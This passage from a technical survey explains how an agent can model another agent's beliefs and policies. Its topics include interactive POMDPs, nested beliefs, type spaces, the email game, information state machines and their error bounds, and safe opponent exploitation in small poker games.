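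| Windows of recent play | see all moves during play | grows exponentially with the length of memory | close to the best-response payoff with high probability, if memory is within the limit and no mistake is permanent |
| Bayesian learning, by Panella and Gmytrasiewicz | receive noisy observations and know the rules of the world and the agent's sensors | 64 direct observations for 5 nodes; far more for about 40 | none for a fixed amount of data |

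## Representing what the other agent believes

A controller predicts what an agent will do without representing what the agent believes or wants. This works as long as conditions stay the same, but when they change, the player needs to know why the agent acted as it did.

Suppose Bob faces the tiger problem and looks only one round ahead. He gains 10 for opening the door with the gold, loses 100 for opening the one with the tiger, and pays 1 to listen. If he gives probability p to the gold being behind a door, opening it earns 10p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is better than −1 only if p is above 0.9. When growls come from the correct side 85% of the time, one growl raises p for the opposite door to 0.85, and a second from the same side raises it to 0.97. Bob therefore waits until he has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, and a controller learned from his behaviour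 will contain that rule.

Now suppose Bob's hearing improves to 95% accuracy, so a single growl is enough for him to choose a door. The old controller still predicts that he will listen again after the first growl. A player who models Bob's belief and payoffs predicts that he will open a door at once, even though he has never done so before.

### Models inside the hidden state

The interactive POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi lets a player, here Ann, plan with such models. The hidden state of her planning problem consists of the state of the world and a model of Bob. As in an ordinary POMDP, she has actions, observations, rewards and rules for how the world changes, but these rules take both players' actions into account.

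A subintentional model of Bob, such as a finite-state controller, predicts his actions from his history alone. An intentional model, or type, consists of Bob's belief and what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call a frame. The frame contains his possible actions and observations, the accuracy of his senses, his understanding of how the world works, his rewards, and how he values later rewards. To predict his action, Ann solves the planning problem that the frame defines and looks up the best action for his belief.

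Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that Ann can't observe Bob's model directly and that her actions can change his beliefs only by changing what he observes.

Bob's belief may itself be about Ann, so the models have levels:

- A level-0 player has beliefs only about the world and treats other players' actions as random noise.
- A level-1 player has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other player.
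- A level-2 player also considers level-1 models, and so on.

### One nested update

After each round, Ann has to update her belief about the world and her belief about Bob's belief together. Let b(s, m) be the probability she gives to the world being in state s and Bob having model m. If a stands for both players' actions, her new belief is

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(Bob's action | m) × T(s′ | s, a) × O_Ann(her observation | s′, a) × O_Bob(his observation | s′, a).

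Here T gives the probability of the next state, and O_Ann and O_Bob give the probabilities of the players' observations. The sum covers every old state, every old model, every action Bob might take and every observation that would turn model m into m′. Ann doesn't see what Bob observes, so she has to consider everything he might have observed and how he would have responded.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a two-player version of the tiger problem as an example. Each player hears growls with 85% accuracy and, if the other opens a door, a creak with 90% accuracy. Opening any door puts the tiger behind a random door for the next round.

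Ann starts with no idea where the tiger is and knows that Bob has none either. With a belief of 0.5 he will listen, and his belief that the tiger is on the left will then be 0.85 or 0.15. Ann also listens. She hears a growl on the left and no creak:

| Tiger | Bob's new belief in "left" | Ann's probability before using her own observation | Ann's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 | 0.7225 |
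| left | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 | 0.1275 |

For the last column, Ann multiplies the rows with the tiger on the left by 0.85 and the others by 0.15, then rescales. The silence changes nothing, because she already knew that Bob would listen. She now believes that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 and that Bob leans left with probability 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745.

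If both listen again and Ann hears the same thing, a second update gives a probability of 0.70 that Bob's belief in "left" is 0.97, 0.26 that it is back at 0.5, and 0.04 that it is 0.03. If Bob looks one round ahead, Ann should expect him to open the right door next with probability 0.70. A model based on the frequency of his past actions would predict more listening, since he has only listened so far.

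### Why the nesting has to stop

Ann can never complete the update if the levels have no limit. A perfectly rational Ann would need a model of Bob that contains a model of her, including the calculation she is doing. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will stop, which no program can do.

The models are built from the bottom up, starting with level 0 and stopping at a chosen level. Even a few levels can require a lot of computation. With M candidate models at each level, solving a problem with l levels means solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels.

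A fixed limit also prevents Ann from representing some opponents. If she reasons at level 2, her models of Bob stop at level 1, so she may mispredict Bob if he reasons at level 2 or above.

### Grouping models that behave alike

Limiting the levels doesn't make the number of models finite. Even a level-0 Bob can have any belief between 0 and 1 about the tiger. But many of these beliefs lead to the same behaviour. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's solution for a level-0 player with three rounds to go, all possible beliefs fall into seven ranges, each with its own plan. The widest runs from 0.175 to 0.825.

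Two models with the same frame are behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same actions after every possible sequence of future observations. Ann can keep one model from each group of equivalent models and still predict Bob exactly. The same principle gives a machine one state for each distinct way its play can continue. Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz used this principle in 2006 to solve interactive POMDPs exactly.

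Sonu and Doshi (2012) point out in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs* that Ann has to solve the models before she can tell which ones are equivalent. Grouping them therefore saves work in tracking and planning, but she still has to do the initial work of solving them.

### Replacing models with controller nodes

Sonu and Doshi give Bob a finite-state controller and replace his model in Ann's hidden state with the controller's current node, so they don't have to list the models. A move from one node to another then represents a change in his belief. If Bob also models Ann, his planning problem contains a controller for her, and so on down to level 0.

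Their method, interactive bounded policy iteration, improves all these controllers together:

1. Start each level's controller with one node and a random action, then expand it to at most one node per available action.
2. Beginning at level 0, calculate the long-run value of each node for every combination of world state and node of the other player's controller.
3. Search for a random mixture of updated plans that does better than an existing node in every combination. If there is one, put it in place of that node.
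4. Move up a level, using the improved controller below as the model of the other player.
5. Repeat until nothing improves. If the method is stuck at a solution that only looks best among nearby alternatives, add a node and continue.

The savings grow with each level. If ten nodes replace 1,000 models of one other player, two levels require 100 combinations instead of a million. Sonu and Doshi tested the method on the two-player tiger problem and on a problem in which two agents maintain a machine together:

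| Level | Tiger: time | Tiger: average reward | Machine: time | Machine: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 s | 11.34 | 15 s | 20.22 |
| 2 | 1,109 s | 12.48 | 39 s | 20.55 |
| 3 | 3,533 s | 13.00 | 117 s | 21.28 |
| 4 | 3,232 s | 13.22 | 157 s | 21.36 |

The best earlier method, which keeps track of individual models, earned 5.34 and 3.15 in the tiger problem at levels 1 and 2 and could not handle higher levels. Within Sonu and Doshi's limit of roughly two hours, the new method also solved a reconnaissance problem with 81 physical states and a money-laundering problem with 99, but only at level 1. The new method may settle on a poor solution, and the steps for escaping one don't always work.

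Ann computes the nodes of these controllers from Bob's rewards and senses, whereas a player using Panella and Gmytrasiewicz's Bayesian method learns controllers from behaviour. Ann can therefore recompute the nodes if Bob's hearing improves. However, each node covers a range of beliefs, so she can no longer tell exactly what Bob believes.

### How a few types encode an endless hierarchy

Harsanyi's approach represents the whole hierarchy of beliefs without building it level by level. A finite type space has a finite set of states of the world, a finite set of types for each player, and a belief for each type. Each belief is a probability distribution over the states and the other players' types.

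The earlier game of private readings needs only two types per player, "read a" and "read b". Each reading is right with probability 0.8, so Ann's types have these beliefs:

| Ann's type | World a, Bob read a | World a, Bob read b | World b, Bob read a | World b, Bob read b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Read b | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Bob's table is the same with the names exchanged. If Ann read a, the first row of her table gives probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 to world a and 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 to Bob having read a, the same second-order belief as before. In Bob's table, the type that read a gives probability 0.68 to Ann having read a, which leads back to the first row of her table.

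Each further step through the tables adds a level of belief. Four rows are enough for infinitely many levels because the types refer to one another. The players must also agree on the tables, which here come from a common prior, a starting distribution they share.

A type space can also describe players who reason about each other's beliefs only to a finite depth. *Bayesian Markov Games with Explicit Finite-Level Types* (Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi, 2016) uses a construction by Willemien Kets in which a player can't tell some of the other's types apart. Suppose two of Bob's types are both sure that the world is in state a but disagree about what Ann believes. If Ann can't tell these types apart, she has a belief about what Bob believes about the world, but not about what he believes she believes. Her expected payoff is then well defined only if both types act the same way. The paper extends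 the construction to games with many rounds, where players update the beliefs in their types after each action they observe.

### What a cut-off can miss: the email game

Rubinstein's 1989 email game shows that very high levels of belief can determine what a rational player does. Ann and Bob each choose A or B. They each earn 1 if both choose A when the world is in state a, or if both choose B when it is in state b. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 2, and all other outcomes pay 0. State b has a probability of 0.2.

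Only Ann learns the state. If it is b, her computer automatically emails Bob's computer, which sends a confirmation. Ann's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many emails their own computer has sent.

It seems that after a few emails both should play B. But the following argument rules this out:

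1. If Ann's computer has sent nothing, the state is a. Playing A is never worse for her, so she plays A.
2. If Bob's computer has sent nothing, the state is almost certainly a, so he also plays A.
3. If Ann's computer has sent one email, she knows the state is b. Either her email got lost, with probability 0.01, or Bob's confirmation did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case Bob plays A. Playing B would therefore earn her at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025 = −0.51, while A earns 0.
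4. If Bob's computer has sent one email, it is again slightly more likely that his last email got lost than that Ann's reply did. If his did, Ann's computer has sent only one email and she plays A, so he does too. The same step applies to every higher number.

The players choose A even after 100 emails. If someone instead announced state b publicly, both playing B would be an equilibrium. After enough emails, the two situations look the same at the first three levels of belief, or at the first 30. A model that includes only those levels represents both situations identically, so it may predict B after the emails too.

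Merging states can cause the same error. Suppose a model records only whether each player's computer has sent at least one email. When Ann's computer has sent one, Bob's has too with probability 0.99. If Bob plays B whenever his computer has sent an email, Ann's expected payoff from playing B is 0.99 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.97. The simplified model therefore has an equilibrium in which both usually play B in state b, but the full game has no such equilibrium.

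Real players may not reason this way. Rubinstein himself found it hard to imagine that someone who saw 17 on their screen would not play B. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite many experiments that suggest people reason about others' beliefs only to a limited and often low depth. A model that cuts off the hierarchy at the right level may therefore predict people better than the full hierarchy does, although it could fail against a program that computes the equilibrium.

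### Learning another agent's beliefs from its actions

So far, Ann has known Bob's frame. *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2018) drops this assumption. In its version of the two-player tiger problem, Ann knows which actions and observations are possible for Bob but has to learn eight numbers: one for his initial belief, two for how he thinks the tiger moves, two for the accuracy of his hearing, and three for his rewards.

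The method keeps 2,000 samples, each with a possible state of the world and a complete model of Bob. In every round it does the following:

1. For each sample, solve Bob's planning problem and draw one of his best actions.
2. Draw the next state of the world, and update Bob's belief for the observations he might have made.
3. Weight the sample by how well it explains Ann's own observation and by how likely Bob's assumed observation was.
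4. Draw a new set of samples in proportion to these weights, then shift each of the eight numbers slightly so that the search continues.

At the start, every probability from 0 to 1 and every reward from −200 to 200 was equally likely. Bob's actual policy was to wait for three growls in a row from the same side. After 50 rounds, the samples had these averages:

| Part of Bob's model | True value | Learned average |
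|---|---|---|
| Initial belief that the tiger is on the left | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Probability that the tiger stays where it is while he listens | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Probability that it is on a given side after he opens a door | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Hearing accuracy when he listens | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Hearing accuracy when he opens a door | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Reward for listening | −1 | −0.95 |
| Reward for finding the tiger | −100 | −99.23 |
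| Reward for finding the gold | 10 | 10.09 |

Over ten runs, the learned models also predicted Bob's actions with fewer errors than a model based on how often he had taken each action or one that gave every action equal probability.

These experiments used only level-1 reasoning. In the longer conference version, Han and Gmytrasiewicz's method also learns the other agent's level. According to the reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018), the tests covered levels 0 to 3 in the tiger problem and a problem with an unmanned aircraft. Models at every level did better than fictitious play. One reviewer doubted that the method would scale, because even these small problems needed 1,000 to 2,000 samples and two levels took a long time to run.

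The learned rewards are surprisingly accurate, given that Bob would make the same choices if all three of his rewards were doubled or if 5 were added to each. His actions therefore can't show that his reward for opening the tiger's door is exactly −100. The accuracy must come partly from the starting assumptions, the way the method redraws its samples, or chance.

### Different beliefs and goals, same actions

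This identification problem involves beliefs as well as rewards. If a person opens a cupboard, they may want a cup and believe the cups are there, or want a plate and believe the plates are there. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes Bayesian inverse planning, which infers goals and beliefs together. This method calculates how likely the observed actions would be for each pair of goal and belief, then combines this with the pair's prior probability. If two pairs make the same actions equally likely, the data can't change the ratio of their probabilities, so a pair that starts out three times as probable as the other stays that way however long the player watches.

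Han and Gmytrasiewicz note that simple behaviour makes the problem worse because more models can produce it. For example, one of their test agents always listens, which is consistent with a very wide range of beliefs and rewards.

Models that fit equally well can still predict different behaviour in new situations. When Bob hears correctly 85% of the time, the Bob who looks one round ahead waits until he has heard two more growls from one door than from the other, whether the penalty for finding the tiger is 70 or 300. When he hears correctly 95% of the time, he opens a door after one growl if the penalty is 70 but listens again if it is 300. The prediction at the start of this section was therefore reliable only because the penalty was known to be 100. A player who has to infer the penalty should keep both possibilities until Bob's behaviour under new conditions rules one out.

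### Inferring what people believe

A player can also infer what the other agent believes from evidence about what that agent has seen. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) does this in a cooking game in which a person and a simulated robot make soup together. Each sees only part of the kitchen but always knows where the other is. The robot keeps a record of where it thinks every object is. It works out which of these objects the person could have seen and uses that to update a separate record of the person's beliefs.

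Kolb and Feigh checked these records by pausing the game every 30 seconds and asking the person two multiple-choice questions about the kitchen or the task. They predicted the answers from the robot's estimate of the person's beliefs, using either handwritten logical rules or a large language model. They report on the project's poster that the predictions were right about 50% to 75% of the time.

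People answered correctly about 60% to 80% of the time, so someone who could see the whole kitchen and always predicted a correct answer would have done about as well. The study shows that a robot can make such predictions with a limited view, but does not clearly show that modelling false beliefs made them more accurate. The robot's own mistakes also affect its estimates of what people believe. In one case, a person put down a plate out of the robot's sight, so the robot wrongly concluded that the person still believed they were holding it.

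*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated household and also demonstrates its method on a real robot. The robot guesses the route a person took between the times it saw them, and assumes they noticed the objects in view along the way. It can then tell the person about an object that has moved if they need it for their next task and probably don't know its new location.

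People also have beliefs about what a machine knows. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) uses the interactive POMDP to track these beliefs, but not to plan. In the study, a person teaches a program a rule for sorting cards into two bins, for example that red cards go in the first, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. People often keep showing red and blue cards and forget to rule out other explanations, such as sorting by shape. They may then think the program has understood the rule when it has not.

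The program has several models of the teacher, each of which assumes a different strength of this habit. It gives more weight to those that predict the cards the teacher actually places. If the teacher seems to overestimate how much information the program has, the program points this out, for example by replying that the class could still be fill instead of shape.

Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, who each taught this program and two versions without a model of the teacher's beliefs. All three could give two statements of feedback at a time. After such feedback, people chose more informative cards when teaching the program with the belief model. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average compared with 3.14 for each of the others. The lessons did not differ significantly in length or in how many unnecessary cards people placed after the program had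 learned the rule. These results concern the effects of the feedback, so they are only indirect evidence that the program inferred the teachers' beliefs correctly.

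## Acting on the model and measuring the gain

An information state machine models another agent and helps the player choose better actions by turning the game into an ordinary Markov decision process. The player's gain depends on how predictable the agent is and how closely the machine's labels match the exact belief. Against an opponent, the player also has to consider what it would lose if the model were wrong.

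### Pairing the game with the machine

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues build the decision process from pairs (s, m), where s is the visible state of the game and m is the current state of the machine. The label of m gives a probability bᵢ to each policy i. If policy i plays action a in state s with probability πᵢ(s, a), the player expects that action with probability

p(a | s, m) = Σᵢ bᵢ πᵢ(s, a).

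This formula supplies everything else the player needs:

- The expected reward of one of the player's own actions is its average reward over the agent's possible actions, weighted by p.
- The probability of moving from (s, m) to (s′, m′) is the sum, over every action a that takes the machine from m to m′, of p(a | s, m) times the probability that the game then moves to s′.

The agent's hidden policy no longer appears, so the player can treat the pairs as fully visible states. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues solve the process by policy iteration, which starts with any plan and computes its long-run value from every pair. It then changes the action at each pair to the one that looks best given those values, and repeats both steps until the plan stops changing.

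Looking ahead matters when the player's own actions affect the later game. Anticipate and avoid is played in a circular corridor of 25 rooms. The player's reward is −10 for sharing a room with the agent, −5 for being one or two rooms away, 0 for three to seven rooms, and 1 for any greater distance. Each move fails with probability 0.2, so the player should start moving away before the agent gets close. To do that, the player needs a belief about which meeting room the agent is heading for.

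The largest machine for this game has 1,289 states, which could form 805,625 pairs with the game's 625 states. The decision process contains 126,395 of these pairs, because most machine states occur only with certain game states. Policy iteration took 431 seconds, longer than it took to build the machine.

### The payoff in the guessing game

The guessing game has only one visible state, so pairing that state with each state of the three-state machine gives three pairs. The agent has two policies, which play A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and after each round it keeps its current policy with probability 0.65.

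| Machine state | Belief in the A-policy | Chance that the next action is A | Expected reward for guessing A | Expected reward for guessing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Last action A | 0.59 | 0.554 | 0.108 | −0.108 |
| Last action B | 0.41 | 0.446 | −0.108 | 0.108 |

The player's guesses don't influence the agent, so the best plan is to take the higher reward in each row. After the first round, this means guessing that the agent will repeat its last action.

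We can confirm the payoff by calculating it directly. If the agent keeps its policy, two successive actions match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If it switches, they match with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The player is therefore right with probability 0.65 × 0.68 + 0.35 × 0.32 = 0.554, and earns 0.554 − 0.446 = 0.108 per round.

A player who tracks beliefs exactly earns the same as the machine, because after an A the exact belief also always favours the A-policy and leads to the same guess. Guessing without looking at the agent's actions earns 0, and a player who knew the agent's current policy would earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The machine earns only 18% of that, but a better model can't close the gap because the agent changes its policy too often for its past actions to reveal much about its next action.

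A longer memory is more useful when the agent is more persistent. If the agent keeps its policy with probability 0.95, repeating the last action earns 0.324 per round, while guessing the most common of the last three actions earns 0.387. At a persistence of 0.65, the three-action rule would earn only 0.069.

### How much an inaccurate belief can cost

In most games, a player can't compare the machine with exact tracking so easily. But with tracking consistency, the player knows in advance that the lost value is at most a constant times λ, the limit on the belief error.

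The argument uses a general theory by Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. They define an information state as a summary of the history that predicts both the expected reward of each action and its own next value as accurately as the full history does. For example, if only an inspection reveals how worn a factory machine is, the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then together form an information state.

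An approximate information state meets the two conditions with limited errors. The pairs (s, m) form one, and the bound on lost value follows in three steps.

**The reward error.** Let b be the exact belief and c the machine's label. The two beliefs may give different probabilities to the agent's next action. Added up over all actions, the differences are at most

Σₐ | Σᵢ (bᵢ − cᵢ) πᵢ(s, a) | ≤ Σᵢ |bᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ λ,

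because each policy's action probabilities add up to 1. If no reward exceeds r in size, the expected reward of any action is therefore wrong by at most rλ.

The exact calculation and the machine's calculation differ only in the probabilities they assign to the agent's actions. Once the agent has acted, both give the same probabilities for what happens next. The transition error, which is the total difference in the probabilities of the next pairs, is therefore also at most λ.

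**The accumulated error.** Let E be the largest error in the long-run value of any situation, and let δ be the discount factor. A wrong transition probability matters only if the possible next pairs have different values. Let ρ be half the difference between the highest and lowest values in the finite decision process. A total difference of λ means that at most λ/2 of the probability is in the wrong place, so the expected next value is wrong by at most ρλ. The value error that remains in the next round is at most E, so

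E ≤ rλ + δρλ + δE, which gives E ≤ λ(r + δρ) / (1 − δ).

This is the theorem of Subramanian and colleagues applied to the machine. Their general bound for two errors e and d is (e + δρd) / (1 − δ).

Following the machine's plan loses at most 2E compared with the best possible plan. The finite model's estimate may be up to E too low for the best plan and up to E too high for the machine's plan, so the machine's plan may score higher in the model even if it is worse by up to 2E.

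Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use a less precise estimate for the first two steps. For each action, they take the highest probability that any policy gives it, then multiply λ by the sum of these probabilities. In the guessing game, the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Their final constant includes this factor in the reward term but omits it from the transition term, and their steps don't justify the omission. The constant is still valid, because the calculation above shows that neither term needs the factor.

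The guarantee can be very weak. With δ = 0.9, the three pairs in the guessing game have values of 0.972, 1.08 and 1.08, so ρ is 0.054. For λ = 0.1, E is at most 1.05 and the loss at most 2.1. That bound is more than twice the 0.972 that a player loses by guessing at random instead of following the best plan, and the machine's plan loses nothing. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, λ would have to be under 0.005.

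The bound is loose because it assumes that the belief is wrong by the full λ in every round, always in the most harmful direction. It also counts errors that don't change the player's action. The bound gets weaker as the player looks further ahead. Since ρ can be as large as r / (1 − δ), the loss bound can reach 2λr / (1 − δ)². This is 200λr at a discount factor of 0.9 and 800λr at 0.95.

### Predicting the next action in furniture assembly and surgery

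For the three test games, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues report the size of each decision process and the time needed to solve it, but no rewards. They measure the gain only on recordings of people at work. One set covers 371 assemblies of four kinds of furniture, and the other has 25 videos of cataract surgery. Neural networks labelled the actions in the first set and the tools in the second.

The other player is now the person doing the task, and the player tries to predict the next action, with the same rewards as in the guessing game. The researchers prepared the game as follows:

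1. They used 75% of the recordings for training and kept the rest for testing.
2. A program called flexfringe learned a finite-state machine from the training sequences. This is the task graph. Its states are stages of the task, and its edges are the actions that lead from one stage to the next.
3. Each training sequence gave a policy. The researchers recorded which edges the sequence used. At each stage, the policy chooses with equal probability among the recorded edges that leave it. If there are none, it chooses any action at random. Sequences that used the same edges gave the same policy.
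4. The researchers built an information state machine for these policies, solved the resulting decision process, and tested the plan on the remaining sequences.

In these experiments the machines grow as ε rises, so unlike in the three test games, ε seems to be the probability that the person keeps the same policy. The table uses this meaning and covers three kinds of furniture and the surgery videos.

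| Task | Probability of keeping the policy | Machine states, λ = 0.01 | Machine states, λ = 0.02 | Average reward per move | Average probability given to the actual action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf drawer (18 stages, 7 policies) | 0.5 | 344 | 189 | 0.137 | 0.407 |
| | 0.6 | 917 | 472 | 0.137 | 0.418 |
| | 0.7 | 3,547 | 1,566 | 0.137 | 0.430 |
| TV bench (18 stages, 13 policies) | 0.5 | 846 | 425 | 0.198 to 0.203 | 0.389 |
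| | 0.6 | 2,852 | 1,263 | 0.210 | 0.404 |
| | 0.7 | no result after 1 hour | failed | – | – |
| Coffee table (15 stages, 12 policies) | 0.5 | 521 | 279 | 0.180 to 0.181 | 0.408 to 0.409 |
| | 0.6 | 1,441 | 705 | 0.178 to 0.181 | 0.420 |
| | 0.7 | no result after 1 hour | failed | – | – |
| Cataract surgery (36 stages, 14 policies) | 0.4 | 399 | 207 | 0.287 | 0.512 |
| | 0.5 | 1,360 | 626 | 0.287 | 0.518 |
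| | 0.6 | no result after 1 hour | 2,404 | 0.287 | 0.525 |

The paper's introduction gives the accuracy of these predictions as up to 40%, which does not match the table. A player who was right 40% of the time would average a reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, but the reported rewards imply accuracies of about 57% to 61% for furniture and 64% for surgery. The 40% may refer to the average probability given to the actual action in the furniture tasks, which differs from accuracy because the most likely action can be the right one even if its probability is well below one half.

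Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues compare their results with random guessing. There are 32 furniture actions and, by their count, 41 surgical ones, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time and average roughly −0.94. This is an easy standard to beat, because the task graph may already rule out most actions at each stage. They don't report how well a player would do by always choosing the most common next action on the graph. The results therefore show that the whole method predicts well, but not how much the belief about policies contributes.

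Making the model more precise by halving λ roughly doubled the number of states but changed the average reward by at most 0.005. The modeled probability that the person keeps a policy also had little effect on the reward, although raising it made the model assign slightly more probability to the action the person actually took. This suggests that people stick to a plan longer than they do in the model, but the construction fails or becomes very slow when this probability is higher.

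The surgery results also rest on little data. A quarter of 25 videos is about six operations. The other 19 or so produced 14 different policies. This suggests that most surgeons' sequences were close to unique, so a new operation might not match any policy on the list.

### Profiting from a model while limiting the risk

The bound on lost value assumes that the agent follows one of the listed policies. An opponent may follow none of them, and it may change its play to exploit the player's plan. Safe exploitation limits how much the player can lose in that case.

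Suppose the agent in the guessing game is an opponent who gains whatever the player loses. A player who guesses A with probability 0.5 earns 0 on average, whatever the opponent does. No strategy can guarantee more, so 0 is the value of the game. If the player's model predicts A with probability 0.8, and that probability is correct, the player earns an average of 0.6 per round by always guessing A. But the player loses 1 per round with this strategy if the opponent starts playing only B.

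The player can also lean towards A by a smaller amount x, guessing A with probability (1 + x) / 2. This earns 0.6x if the model is right and loses at most x if it is wrong. A player willing to risk 0.1 per round can therefore earn 0.06.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) traces this kind of limit to McCracken and Bowling, who call a strategy ε-safe if its worst-case result is within ε of the game's value. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar limit to every plan the player uses, including those meant only to gather information. Linear constraints define the set of plans that meet the limit, so linear programming can find the one that does best against the model. Errors in the model can reduce the player's profit but can't push the worst-case result below the limit.

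#### Better terms in larger games

In the guessing game, the gain is always proportional to the risk. Larger games can offer more gain for the same risk, because some changes in strategy exploit a weak opponent without losing much to a strong one.

A restricted Nash response is one way to find such changes. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can play freely otherwise. At p = 0, the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is the best response to the model. In the guessing game, the solution switches at p = 0.625 from guessing evenly to always guessing A. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, it changes more gradually. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found that against one opponent with many small weaknesses, p = 0.5 captured 46% of the gain from a full best response at 6% of the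 risk.

The best p differs between opponents, so Li and Huang choose it during play:

1. The player counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations, such as facing a bet with a strong hand. For each action, it computes a range that is likely to contain the true frequency, however long the game has lasted.
2. It treats an action as a weakness only if the whole range is more than 0.1 away from the equilibrium frequency. The chance of even one false alarm during a match is at most 5%.
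3. It builds a cautious model from the nearest edge of the range. For example, if an opponent should fold 30% of the time and the range is 45% to 60%, the model increases folding by only 15 percentage points.
4. It computes a restricted response for several values of p.
5. For each candidate strategy, it calculates how much the strongest possible opponent could win beyond the value of the game. It plays the candidate only if this amount, B, is within a fixed budget.

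The fifth step guarantees that, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the player's expected result is at least the value of the game minus B. B is calculated from the rules and the player's own strategy, without using the model of the opponent, so the guarantee holds even if the model is completely wrong or the opponent knows the player's strategy.

In tests against 24 programmed Leduc opponents, Li and Huang's method eventually gained 6.2 times as much per hand as a rule that exploits an opponent fully, but only once the evidence is strong. That rule never began exploiting any of the 12 opponents with many small weaknesses. A method that used the same model but mixed the best response with equilibrium play could lose 2.04 chips per hand, 13.6 times the budget. Li and Huang's method stayed within the budget in all 36,000 hands they checked across three games.

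The method needs a game small enough for the player to compute the strongest reply exactly. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches provided too little evidence to confirm many weaknesses. The guarantee covers only expected results, so bad luck can still cause larger losses. A permitted expected loss of 0.15 chips per hand can add up to 120 chips over 800 hands.

#### Limiting the total loss

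A player can instead limit the loss over the whole match and take larger risks only after winning. In the guessing game, suppose the player starts with an allowance of 1 and leans towards A by 30% of its current allowance, up to a maximum lean of 1. The allowance grows by the size of the lean, which is the player's expected gain, if the opponent plays A, and shrinks by the same amount if the opponent plays B. Since the player never risks more than 30% of what is left, its total expected loss stays below 1.

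If the opponent does play A with probability 0.8, the allowance typically grows by about 15% per round. After about nine rounds, the player can guess A almost every time, and its earnings approach 0.6 per round. An opponent who plays A at first to set a trap loses to the player during that time, and the player can later lose no more than those gains plus the original allowance.

*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for symmetric zero-sum games. A player can keep its total loss below a constant however long the match lasts, while its gain from an exploitable opponent grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

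With no starting allowance, the player depends on what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts, which are mistakes that benefit even an equilibrium strategy. The guessing game has none, since guessing evenly earns exactly 0 against every opponent. If the opponent had a third action that always gave the player 1, then each time the opponent used it, the player could risk that 1 in later rounds and still expect to break even at worst.

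## Testing the model and recognising its failures

Some errors in a model show up as poor predictions. Others appear only when the player does something new, so a model can fit everything the player has observed and still be wrong. The remedy depends on the cause, which may lie in the data, the list of policies, the assumed rate of switching, the number of states or the opponent itself.

### Situations that have never come up

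The player can count how often each edge of the machine has come up in play. An edge that has never come up is still a guess, even if the rest of the machine predicts well.

An agent that always cooperates and one that plays grim trigger differ only on such an edge. As long as the player cooperates, both models assign the same probability to every observed action, so Bayes' rule never changes the player's belief about which agent it faces. The player must defect to find out. *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) points out that no learner can play optimally against both agents, because that one defection ends cooperation with grim trigger forever.

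In the earlier example, where each round counted 0.9 times as much as the one before, defecting was worth the risk only if the probability p that the agent always cooperates was above 44%. For any discount factor δ, the same comparison gives the condition

p > 1 − 1 / (2δ).

The threshold is zero at δ = 0.5 and approaches 50% as later rounds count for more.

The test is worth making at a much lower p if the player will meet more opponents of the same kind. Suppose it plays two of them for 100 rounds each, without discounting. Against the first, the player cooperates for 98 rounds, defects in round 99 and observes the reply in round 100, when the player would defect anyway. If the opponent plays grim trigger, the early defection lowers the player's total payoff by 2. If the opponent always cooperates, the player gains 2 from the early defection and 198 more from the second opponent, whom it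 can exploit from the start. The test is now worth making if p is above 1%.

Chakraborty and Stone design a learner for such repeated encounters. It stores a model of each opponent and tries to match new opponents to the stored models. Their example is an auctioneer who sells one item after another to the same pool of bidders. Within a single encounter, the learner assumes that the opponent will respond to any untried history in the way that is best for the learner. This assumption makes it explore, but would also make it defect against grim trigger. Carmel and Markovitch's look-ahead method would account for that risk, provided its candidate models include grim trigger.

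### When the right policy is not on the list

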